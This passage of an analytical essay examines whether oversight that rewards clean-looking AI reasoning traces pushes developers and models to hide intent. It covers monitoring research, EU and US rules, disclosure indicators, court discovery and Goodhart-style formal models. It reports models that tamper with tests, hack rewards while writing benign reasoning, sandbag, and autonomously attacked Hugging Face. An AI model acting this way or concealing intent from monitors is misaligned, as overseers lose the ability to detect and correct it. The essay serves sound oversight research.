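# When oversight rewards clean-looking AI reasoning: do audits, scorecards and regulators teach developers and models to hide intent?

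## The claim and the background it needs

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. In chain-of-thought monitoring, overseers read that text for signs that a model is about to do something it should not. The method works only while the text is related to what the model then does. In experiments, models trained to stop writing about bad behaviour have sometimes continued the behaviour without writing about it. The worry is that auditors, published scorecards and regulators could cause the same result on a larger scale by favouring companies whose models' reasoning looks innocent.

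### Reasoning models, rewards and monitors

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to produce working, sometimes at great length, before the final answer. This working is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. On a programming task, it might contain a plan, a first attempt, a remark that the attempt failed, and a second plan.

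Developers build this habit with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often just a program) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. In outcome-based training, the grader scores only the result, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. The trace itself isn't scored, so training shapes it only through its contribution to the result.

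Most of the case for reading traces rests on that last fact. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty authors from AI companies, universities, non-profits and the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model's ordinary outputs face pressure to look helpful and harmless. This is a form of optimisation pressure, meaning anything in training or selection that favours some outputs over others. Outcome-based training puts little of this pressure on the trace, so the trace can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

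Cheating here usually means reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a model that was supposed to make some software work. It wrote in its trace that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that the existing code would pass. Researchers describe such a passage as showing intent. The word is shorthand for a plan that appears in the trace and that the model then carries out, and using it doesn't require a view on whether models want anything.

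A monitor is a person or another model that reads a model's traces, actions or both and flags what looks wrong. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. In the conference talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that, besides reward hacking, a monitor should catch deliberate bugs in code, obedience to malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in a document, and sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on a test.

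According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading a model's trace as well as its behaviour can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. With the fudged test, for example, a reviewer who saw only the edited file would have to guess whether the edit was an honest correction, whereas a sentence in the trace announcing a fudge would leave little to guess about. Traces also help after the event. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that the models' traces were one of the only ways investigators pieced together what had happened (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026).

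### Why traces can be informative

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful traces, and the stronger one is how the models compute. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token. The number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass. A result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom for more work only if the model writes it down as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one must therefore run through the written text, much as a person needs paper to do long division.

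Korbak and colleagues derive from this what they call the externalised reasoning property. For sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand what it writes there. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability is an observation about current models, which learn to write from human text and have mostly kept to its meanings. That could stop being true, because nothing in a transformer prevents it from giving ordinary words private meanings.

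The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. Korbak noted that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of the trace even when a researcher instructs them to. Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its trace may contain, and low controllability helps overseers. But a habit is a weaker guarantee than a structural limit. A penalty on long traces might train the habit away, and a model might also drop it if it knows somebody is reading.

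These reasons bear on monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing and whether it is misbehaving. In measurements so far, most frontier models have been fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and the structural reason has recently weakened. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's model of September 2026 is much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at answering multi-step questions without writing out any reasoning. Some safety researchers were also alarmed by reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that sends information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything, because this too lets the model do more of its work without writing it down. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the ability to rely on this kind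 of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

### Why a clean trace is weak evidence

A trace in which a model says it is cheating is strong evidence that it is, but a clean-looking trace, one in which a reader finds no sign of bad intent, is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. If the task does not require written working, the model can do the incriminating reasoning in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without writing any of it down. On a hard task some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, but Korbak and colleagues concede that this could be the harmless part. Some harmful actions may also take very little reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust models with high-stakes work. Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety for these reasons, and they recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety measures.

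Traces can also mislead when a model is under no pressure to hide anything. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid working, especially on harder problems, even with no adversary or monitor. A model may need written reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning derives the answer incorrectly. A mismatch between trace and result therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is concealing something, and a tidy trace may not show how it actually reached the answer. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report of test results and known risks published with the model, OpenAI similarly cautions that observing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

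### What happens when training penalises the trace

The core laboratory finding comes from experiments by Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues report from these experiments that penalising visible bad intent can hide the intent without stopping the misbehaviour. They say cautiously that such training might make the reasoning trace reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes the same experiments more bluntly, as reward hacking with benign-looking traces. Researchers use the term obfuscation for reasoning text that no longer shows the intent behind the behaviour.

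A model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If cheating still raises its score on the task, training favours cheating silently, which earns the reward without the penalty. Obfuscation is not inevitable, however. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought* observes that traces have stayed legible under such pressure in some settings and degraded in others.

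Obfuscation would make a clean-looking trace weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 tasks, and its trace reveals the cheating in 8 of those 10. The overseer sees 92 clean-looking traces, 2 of which conceal a cheat. Now suppose that training against the trace cuts the number of revealing traces from 8 to 2, but the model still cheats just as often. The overseer sees 98 clean-looking traces, which looks like progress, but 8 of them conceal a cheat. The chance that a clean-looking trace conceals a cheat has risen from about 1 in 46 to about 1 in 12.

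### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists knew this pattern long before reasoning models existed. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People now use Goodhart's law more loosely to mean that a measure loses its value as a measure once people or systems earn rewards for scoring well on it.

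The American social scientist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion, arguably earlier. Campbell's law says that the more an organisation uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to track. One of his examples came from schools in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and defended this by saying everyone had agreed that the goal was a better score on that test.

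The second part of Campbell's law is important for AI. Teaching the answers spoiled the test as a measure and also took time away from reading or arithmetic. Similarly, a developer that trained its models to produce reassuring traces could make those traces unreliable for everyone who reads them, including its own safety staff.

### From training runs to institutions

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues briefly extended this worry beyond the laboratory. They considered having developers show users the models' reasoning traces, so that users could notice and report problems. But they thought this could put developers under significant pressure to supervise the traces directly, both to make them "look safe" and to avoid everyday legal and reputational trouble. That supervision might destroy the traces' monitorability. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation for or against showing traces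 to users.

Six months later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a brief with the same title as the earlier paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks developers to prefer, all else equal, not to train traces to "look nice". It declines to recommend public disclosure of traces, so that developers can prioritize faithful reasoning without outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" it.

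Both statements are forecasts. Neither document offers a case in which a developer trained a model to produce traces that would please readers outside the company. The Forum's position also suits its members, who have commercial reasons to keep traces private, since a competitor can train its own models on them. That doesn't refute the forecast, and Korbak and colleagues include academics and government researchers who have no such interest, but the forecast needs evidence from elsewhere. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* draws nearly the opposite practical conclusion from the same fragility, arguing that developers should give third parties access to traces and disclose specific indicators of how monitorable their models are.

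### The claim as three links

The general claim applies to anyone with power over a developer's sales, permissions or reputation, including auditors and regulators as well as the users and the public that the two documents referred to. It can be called an institutional Goodhart effect, in which the regulator's or auditor's measure improves but what it was meant to measure does not. For reasoning traces, the effect requires three things to happen in sequence.

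Link A is that institutions reward clean-looking traces. They might do so by design, with a score that counts alarming passages, or by accident, if newspapers print the most alarming lines of a candid trace and customers leave. Rewarding monitorability is different, because a model that writes "let's hack" before it hacks does badly on cleanliness but well on monitorability. Both Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum want developers to publish monitorability results. Reading the texts of existing legal duties, audits and scorecards can settle, at least in part, whether they reward cleanliness or monitorability.

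Link B is that developers respond by making traces look clean. They can do this directly by penalising bad-looking text during training, but Korbak and colleagues describe several ways it can happen without that decision. Training that makes final answers more pleasing can also change the trace, because much the same machinery produces both. Human raters who can see the trace may mark an answer down because its trace looks bad. A developer may use a monitor to find and repair training tasks that invite cheating, and over many training runs this could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. A company could also edit or summarise the traces before outsiders see them, without changing the model. Outsiders would then read an unreliable version, while the developer's own monitors would still have the original.

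Link C is that models then hide intent instead of dropping it. The laboratory finding is evidence about this link alone, and the opposite could happen here too. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision, or training on the reasoning itself as well as the result, could lead models to reason in safer ways. They think a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in behaviour. The Forum leaves the same possibility open. If such training worked, a trace would look clean because the model had stopped misbehaving, and an institution that rewarded clean traces would have done some good.

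## Rules and disclosures: what institutions now reward

Link A, the claim that institutions reward clean-looking traces, can be tested against documents more directly than the rest of the argument. A rule might reward clean traces, or informative ones from which an overseer can tell what the model did. It might reward access, so that a developer complies by letting outsiders read the traces, whatever they contain. Or it might ignore traces and apply only to outcomes such as accidents and security breaches. The European rules and the main disclosure proposal mostly reward access and informative traces. Some indirect pressure towards clean traces arises when somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or when an alarming trace could become public.

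### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models or recall them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

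The chapter refers to reasoning traces in several places:

| Part of the chapter | What it provides | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Outside evaluators get free access to the traces, if available, of the most capable version on the market and of the matching version with the fewest safeguards | Access |
| Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Teams that evaluate the model, inside and outside the company, get access to traces where appropriate | Access |
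| Measure 5.1 | As one possible safeguard, companies filter out training data that could lead to unfaithful traces | An informative trace |
| Measure 7.5 | Companies tell the EU's AI Office about changes that bear on their safeguards, for example if people find the traces harder to read | An informative trace |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | As one way to show that a test is sound, evaluators use readable traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | An informative trace |
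| Commitment 9 | Companies report serious incidents and analyse the outputs that led to them, with no mention of traces | Outcomes |

None of these provisions gives a company credit for traces that contain nothing alarming, but some are more binding than others. Providing access is a commitment, except for models at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. The provisions on informative traces are examples of how to meet broader commitments, so a company could probably follow the chapter without acting on every example.

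Measure 3.5 also bars companies from training their models on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Otherwise, a developer could collect the traces that had worried an evaluator and train the model to stop producing them. A developer could still do this less directly, by reading the evaluator's findings and training on similar examples it writes itself.

Measure 7.3 also comes close to describing obfuscation. It requires companies to describe the limitations of their safeguards to the AI Office, for example that training on bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify. A developer that had penalised bad-looking traces would seem to fall squarely within that example.

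The European Commission can also test models itself. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request source code, model weights and as much access as the company's own employees have. Article 2, which covers this access, doesn't mention chains of thought, but employee-level access would presumably include them wherever staff can read them. The Commission may also require a company to switch off logging of the Commission's activity where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation depend on it. This makes the evaluation harder to game, since a company can't easily train a model to look good on prompts it has never seen. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

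Even so, the Code can reward a clean trace indirectly. A signatory may release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. The risks it must assess include loss of control, which the drafters link to deception and misalignment. An evaluator who finds a plan to evade oversight in a trace therefore has evidence against release. If two models are equally dangerous but only one writes such plans in its traces, that model's developer will have a harder time justifying release, unless evaluators also check whether the absence of plans in the other model's traces is evidence of lower risk. The glossary's entry on representative traces supports this check, but only as an example of good practice.

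### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers, a financial news site, describes both laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

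The duty to report incidents is a rule about outcomes, because an incident triggers it regardless of how the model's reasoning looked beforehand. The duty to publish a framework is harder to classify. It could reward a clean reasoning trace, an informative one or neither, depending on what the developer puts in the framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with the California law and the EU Code. The framework covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. Trace monitoring is one way to watch for that risk, so promises about monitoring could easily end up in documents of this kind.

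The Illinois audits could then give such promises more force. If an auditor checks a developer against its own framework, what the audit rewards depends on the framework's wording. The audit would reward clean-looking traces if the developer had promised that monitors would flag fewer than a certain number, and informative traces if it had promised that monitors would catch a certain share of deliberately planted misbehaviour. The first audits are due in 2028, so there is no record yet of which kind of promise auditors will check.

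### OpenAI's safety cases

A developer's internal release process can create the same incentives as an outside regulator, and probably sooner, because it determines whether a team can ship its model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

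OpenAI's safety arguments rest partly on trace monitoring. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy. In its post on whether models can control their reasoning, OpenAI lists trace monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review by AI agents. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was expanding its trace monitoring. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the company has said that its monitor would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

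What a safety case rewards depends on how it uses this evidence. The simplest argument, that monitors read a great many traces and found little wrong, rewards clean traces if used on its own. OpenAI's post warns that if models learned to reshape their reasoning under observation, evaluations could overestimate how safe they are.

A better argument would start with runs in which testers already know whether the model misbehaved, and measure how often the monitor is right. Guan and colleagues released code for one such score, g-mean², along with most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability tests. The score multiplies the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags by the share of harmless runs that it doesn't flag. Take the earlier hypothetical model, whose traces revealed 8 of its 10 cheats. If the monitor catches those 8 and raises no false alarms, the score is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. After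 training against the trace, only 2 of the 10 cheats show, so the score falls to 0.2, while the number of clean-looking traces rises from 92 to 98. A safety case based on the number of clean-looking traces would therefore look stronger even though the monitor's score had dropped sharply.

In practice a safety case would probably need both figures, because the monitor's measured accuracy determines how far a lack of alarms can be trusted. Measuring monitorability doesn't remove the reward for clean traces. Once a developer has shown that its monitor works, each further alarm weakens the case for release, so the developer benefits from fewer alarms. The safeguard is to measure the monitor's accuracy again on the finished model, after any training that could have changed what the model writes.

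### What developers disclose

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, first presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, is the fullest proposal for public reporting. That version had four indicators plus third-party access. In November, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy revised it to make access an indicator too. They also added details of the model's architecture to that indicator, because models with new designs may do more of their reasoning outside the text.

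The four original indicators are:

- Naturalness is how easily a person can follow the trace. A language model, calibrated against human ratings, scores it from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).
- Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. No single test is enough, so Davies and Bearman propose a set. Testers can plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. They can alter the trace and see whether performance suffers, or reword it and look for a drop, which would suggest that the exact wording had carried hidden information.
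- Detection is the proportion of harmful behaviours that get past the monitoring system in standard scenarios.
- Uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the trace as well as the model's actions.

Most of these indicators reward informative traces. Detection and uplift are the hardest to improve by cleaning up the text, because the testers know what the model did and a trace that hides it makes the scores worse. The faithfulness tests are also somewhat resistant to this. Naturalness measures only readability, so a fluent trace that conceals a cheat could score 4 out of 4. A developer judged mainly on naturalness would have reason to produce pleasant, orderly reasoning, which could still hide what the model did.

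Davies and Bearman acknowledge that developers might optimise for the reported numbers. Partly for this reason, they specify what to disclose but let the developer choose the test, which leaves no single test to game. They also argue that a developer who gamed one indicator and neglected the others would publish visibly inconsistent results. But a developer free to choose the test can pick the one on which its model looks best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) instead favours standardised evaluations.

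*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* includes an audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report, covering system cards and published research up to mid-October 2026. It grades each company on each indicator as full, partial or not reported. All three receive "full" for uplift and "partial" for everything else. A "partial" typically means that the developer tested only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper but not in the system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

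Davies and Bearman conclude that no developer reports all five indicators, but that each indicator has been reported by at least one developer, so reporting the full set is feasible. This is a little generous, since the evidence for four of the five is only partial reporting. No company publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. There is no standard benchmark for detection. Even the uplift figures use different tasks and metrics, so readers can't use them to rank the three companies. Most of the results come from private evaluations that outsiders would struggle to repeat.

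Still, the companies have published unfavourable results. OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier ones. OpenAI's report drew scrutiny from the press and from a US senator, Chris Van Hollen, but the company released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman infer that reputation matters but may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI also drew this scrutiny by measuring a problem and publishing the result, and a company that measured less might have avoided it. Such scrutiny rewards informative traces only if publishing nothing hurts a developer at least as much as publishing a bad result.

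### Courts and records of AI reasoning

Lawsuits could create a more direct incentive to keep alarming text out of traces. During discovery in an American case, each side can obtain relevant documents from the other. Courts have started to decide whether those documents include people's exchanges with AI systems, and so far they have disagreed.

Weinstein, Richter and Epstein compare five decisions from 2026 in *Are AI Legal Chats by Non-Lawyer Officers and Directors Discoverable?* In *U.S. v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude were discoverable. The defendant's lawyer had not directed them, and the terms of use gave no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a chief executive had asked ChatGPT how to avoid a payment to key employees of a company that Krafton had acquired. A Delaware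 court compared the advice with what the executive then did, found that the reasons given for dismissing the employees were a pretext, and extended the period for earning the payment by 258 days.

Courts in Michigan, Colorado and Texas ruled the other way. They treated AI exchanges or uploaded documents as work product, which is material that a party prepares for litigation and can usually withhold. The protection had limits. The Texas court, for example, ordered the plaintiff to identify every discovery document it had given to ChatGPT. Courts have also generally protected lawyers' own prompts, according to Inside Class Actions, a legal blog. But the blog warns that courts could order companies to produce prompts and outputs from employees outside the legal department.

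These cases all concern what people typed into an AI system and what they received in return, not the traces that a developer's own models produce during training, testing or internal use. It seems reasonable to infer that courts would order a developer to hand over those traces, because work-product protection covers only material prepared for litigation, and most traces are a by-product of ordinary business. But a court could treat a model's reasoning differently from a conversation, or find a request for millions of traces excessive.

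If courts did order developers to produce reasoning traces, a trace of a model planning something harmful could help a plaintiff show that the developer knew of a danger, particularly if a monitor had flagged it. A developer would then benefit from clean-looking traces even if its models behaved no better. Of the pressures considered here, this one would fit link A most closely, but it has the least direct evidence.

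Developers could reduce the exposure in easier ways than retraining the model. Weinstein and colleagues advise companies to include AI exchanges in their document-retention policies and to consider having lawyers direct any use of AI for legal advice. These steps affect who creates a record and how long it is kept, but not its wording. A developer worried about discovery might likewise store fewer traces, but companies must preserve evidence once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, and signatories to the European Commission's Code must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

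### The training that outsiders cannot see

Rules and court decisions can show which traces would benefit a developer, but not whether the developer has changed its training in response. Davies and Bearman's disclosure proposal deliberately leaves this gap open. Its indicators came from a list of 21 candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One candidate, optimisation pressure on the trace, would reveal directly whether a developer had trained its model's reasoning to look a certain way. It received the top score for informativeness, as the best-documented cause of obfuscation, but the bottom score for external verifiability. Its total was 12 out of 25, against 22 for third-party access to traces, and it didn't make the final set. These scores are rough, since one author assigned them and another reviewed them, but an outsider still can't confirm a company's account of its own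 training, and companies guard the details as commercial secrets.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a partial substitute in which developers report faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training. They could do this without revealing their training recipe. A sharp fall would suggest that something in those stages had damaged the trace, but it would not show why the developer had made the change or whether it had a regulator in mind.

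The EU's AI Office is better placed than the public to find out whether a company has trained its models to produce reassuring traces. Signatories to the Code must describe their training methods in the reports they send to the office and, on request, supply a detailed account of their safeguards. The versions they publish can be summaries that leave out sensitive commercial information. A company that had trained its models this way might therefore have to tell the AI Office while disclosing very little to the public.

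## Formal models: when rewarding appearances backfires

Even with a full account of how a company trained its AI model, a regulator would have to work out which steps an outside score had influenced, and whether those steps made the model safer or only made it look safer. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of similar problems. These can show what has to be true for a reward for good appearances to backfire, leaving real safety lower than it would have been with a smaller reward or none. Formal models can't establish what AI developers do in practice.

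### How an outside score reaches training

Suppose a published scorecard gives developers credit for reasoning traces with few alarming passages. A developer that wants more credit has at least five ways to get it:

| Route | What the developer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward | Penalises alarming text in the trace during reinforcement learning | The model |
| Data filtering | Removes examples with alarming traces from the training data | The model |
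| Checkpoint choice | Saves several versions during training and releases the one with the cleanest traces | Which model the public gets |
| Repeated repair | Fixes each fault that the traces reveal, retrains and reads the traces again | The model |
| Editing | Summarises or cuts the traces before outsiders read them | Only the record |

The laboratory finding on obfuscation involved direct reward, but filtering training examples can have a similar effect without any penalty. A developer preparing examples for a model to imitate would naturally drop any whose trace states a plan to fake a result. But if the developer can't reliably check the results, some examples will remain in which a model faked a result without mentioning it, and the new model will learn from those. A filter that caught these examples too would do no damage, so the risk depends on how well the developer can judge actions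 without the trace.

Repeatedly fixing the flaws that a model's traces reveal is only partly good engineering. Suppose 20 flaws in a developer's training tasks give the model chances to cheat, and its traces reveal 15 of them. Once the developer fixes those 15, the model has far fewer chances to learn to cheat, but its traces reveal none of the five remaining flaws. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes AI behaviour in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that gain or lose influence through selection. In those terms, repair selects against patterns that show up in the trace but not against those that don't.

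Choosing among checkpoints doesn't change any of them. Editing changes only the reasoning traces, so an outsider who obtains the unedited traces can undo its effect. Unedited traces won't undo the effect of direct reward, filtering or repair, because in those cases the model itself writes the clean-looking text.

All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Developers can expose traces to reward by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding only outputs can also change the trace in a second way, besides the spillover from training on final answers. A model generates each token from the ones before it, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer then also reinforces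 the trace. A scorecard could therefore affect traces even if it never mentioned them.

### Choosing a model and changing one

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by how the link between a measure and a goal breaks. Choosing a checkpoint by its score belongs to the mildest kind, regressional Goodhart. If a measure is the goal plus random noise, picking the highest scorer selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. Suppose real safety and noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread across a developer's checkpoints. A checkpoint that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, 5 points safer. The score overstates the gain, but the developer still does better than by choosing at random.

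Stricter selection can produce much worse results, depending on the errors in the score. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study what happens to the goal as the minimum acceptable score rises. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the error varies less than the goal, raising the minimum keeps improving results. The score gradually becomes useless for ranking the candidates that pass, but those candidates are still good, an outcome the paper calls benign.

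In the other main case, the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve), and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. The expected value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as the bar rises. Trace scores might behave like this if a few checkpoints had stopped writing down their plans altogether. Those checkpoints would have enormous errors, and a strict search for the cleanest traces would select them. This risk is much smaller for a developer choosing among four checkpoints than for one comparing thousands.

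Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure stops working outside the range where it was tested. For example, an auditor might establish that a trace score tracks misbehaviour among models that mention most of their bad plans, but the same score may mean very little for a model that mentions none.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation" for cases where somebody sets the measure directly, which requires no selection. In their example, a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching the pupils anything, which makes the grades useless as a guide to learning. Editing reasoning traces fits this description, and so does rewarding the trace directly if the model's behaviour stays the same.

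In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims influences the measure. The agent could be the AI model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this possibility aside because the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough for such strategies, and it warned that its results might break down for models that were. The agent could also be a developer responding to an institution's reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the supposed case of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. They model the incentive by adding the regulator's measure to the agent's original goal. Whether the outcome is bad depends on how strongly the agent already cared about the real goal and how easily it can raise the measure by other means.

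### Dividing effort between safety and appearance

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out this dependence for people who divide their effort between several tasks. In one of their cases, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If all three draw on the same limited effort, any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality. A fixed fee works better, provided the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part.

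A small version of the model describes a developer facing an outside score. Let *a* be its effort on real safety and *b* its effort on appearance, such as making traces read well. The score is *a* + *kb*, so each unit of real safety adds one point and each unit of appearance adds *k*. The score counts toward the developer's sales or permissions with weight *w*. The developer also gains *v* from each unit of real safety regardless of the score, perhaps by avoiding accidents. Effort lowers its payoff by (*a* + *b*)²/2, so each further unit lowers it by more than the last, whichever task it goes to.

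An additional unit of real safety brings in *w* + *v*, and one of appearance brings in *wk*. Both cost the same, so the developer puts all its effort into whichever brings in more. It chooses appearance once *wk* exceeds *w* + *v*, or *w*(*k* − 1) > *v*. With *v* = 1 and *k* = 3, it switches at *w* = 0.5. The developer keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost more than it brings in, which gives the "shared cost" columns below. The "separate costs" columns replace the cost with *a*²/2 + *b*²/2, so work on one task no longer raises the cost of the other.

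| Weight *w* | Shared cost: safety *a* | Shared cost: appearance *b* | Shared cost: score | Separate costs: safety *a* | Separate costs: appearance *b* | Separate costs: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7 |

With a shared cost, a modest weight on the score raises real safety from 1 to 1.4. But at a weight of 0.6, real safety drops to zero while the score nearly quadruples. A regulator who saw only the score would conclude that the heavier weight had greatly improved safety.

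When the costs are separate, the backfire disappears. Real safety equals *w* + *v*, so it rises with the weight no matter how easy appearance is to improve. The score still overstates the developer's improvement. As the weight increases from 0 to 0.6, the score rises sevenfold, while real safety rises by 60%.

Most companies are probably somewhere in between. If the tasks compete only partly, with a cost of (*a*² + *b*²)/2 + *ab*/2, real safety rises to 1.2 at a weight of 0.2 and then declines slowly. At a weight of 0.6 it is about 0.93, slightly below its level with no score. So the sudden collapse in the table depends on assuming that the two tasks compete completely, but scoring can still backfire more gradually when they compete only partly.

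How much the tasks compete depends on staff, computing time and release dates. Their costs are nearly separate if a company can hire another team to tidy up traces, and nearly shared if safety and presentation need the same few specialists in the last month before a release. Even with separate costs, work on appearance can reduce safety directly, for instance when training on traces makes the developer's own monitor less reliable. With separate costs and the same numbers, real safety falls as the weight rises if each unit of appearance destroys more than a third of a unit of safety.

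Institutions have some influence over every term in the condition *w*(*k* − 1) > *v*. They can lower *w* by putting less weight on the score. They can raise *v* by making developers pay for actual harm, and doubling *v* moves the switch from a weight of 0.5 to 1. They can also lower *k* by using tests that are hard to satisfy by appearance alone. If *k* is 1 or less, the switch doesn't happen at any weight.

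Safety rules can also backfire when no one is faking safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for one use. The regulator observes true safety perfectly and sets a legal minimum. As an invented example, suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns the companies 2, split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5 units, for a total of 1.

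A minimum of 0.9 that applies only to the specialist lowers the product's safety from 1 to 0.9. The general-purpose developer can now add nothing, because it knows the specialist must supply the whole 0.9 to stay in business. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums on both companies can avoid this. Even with a perfectly accurate measure of safety, a regulator would still have to decide which companies must meet the minimum.

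### Qualities that no score covers

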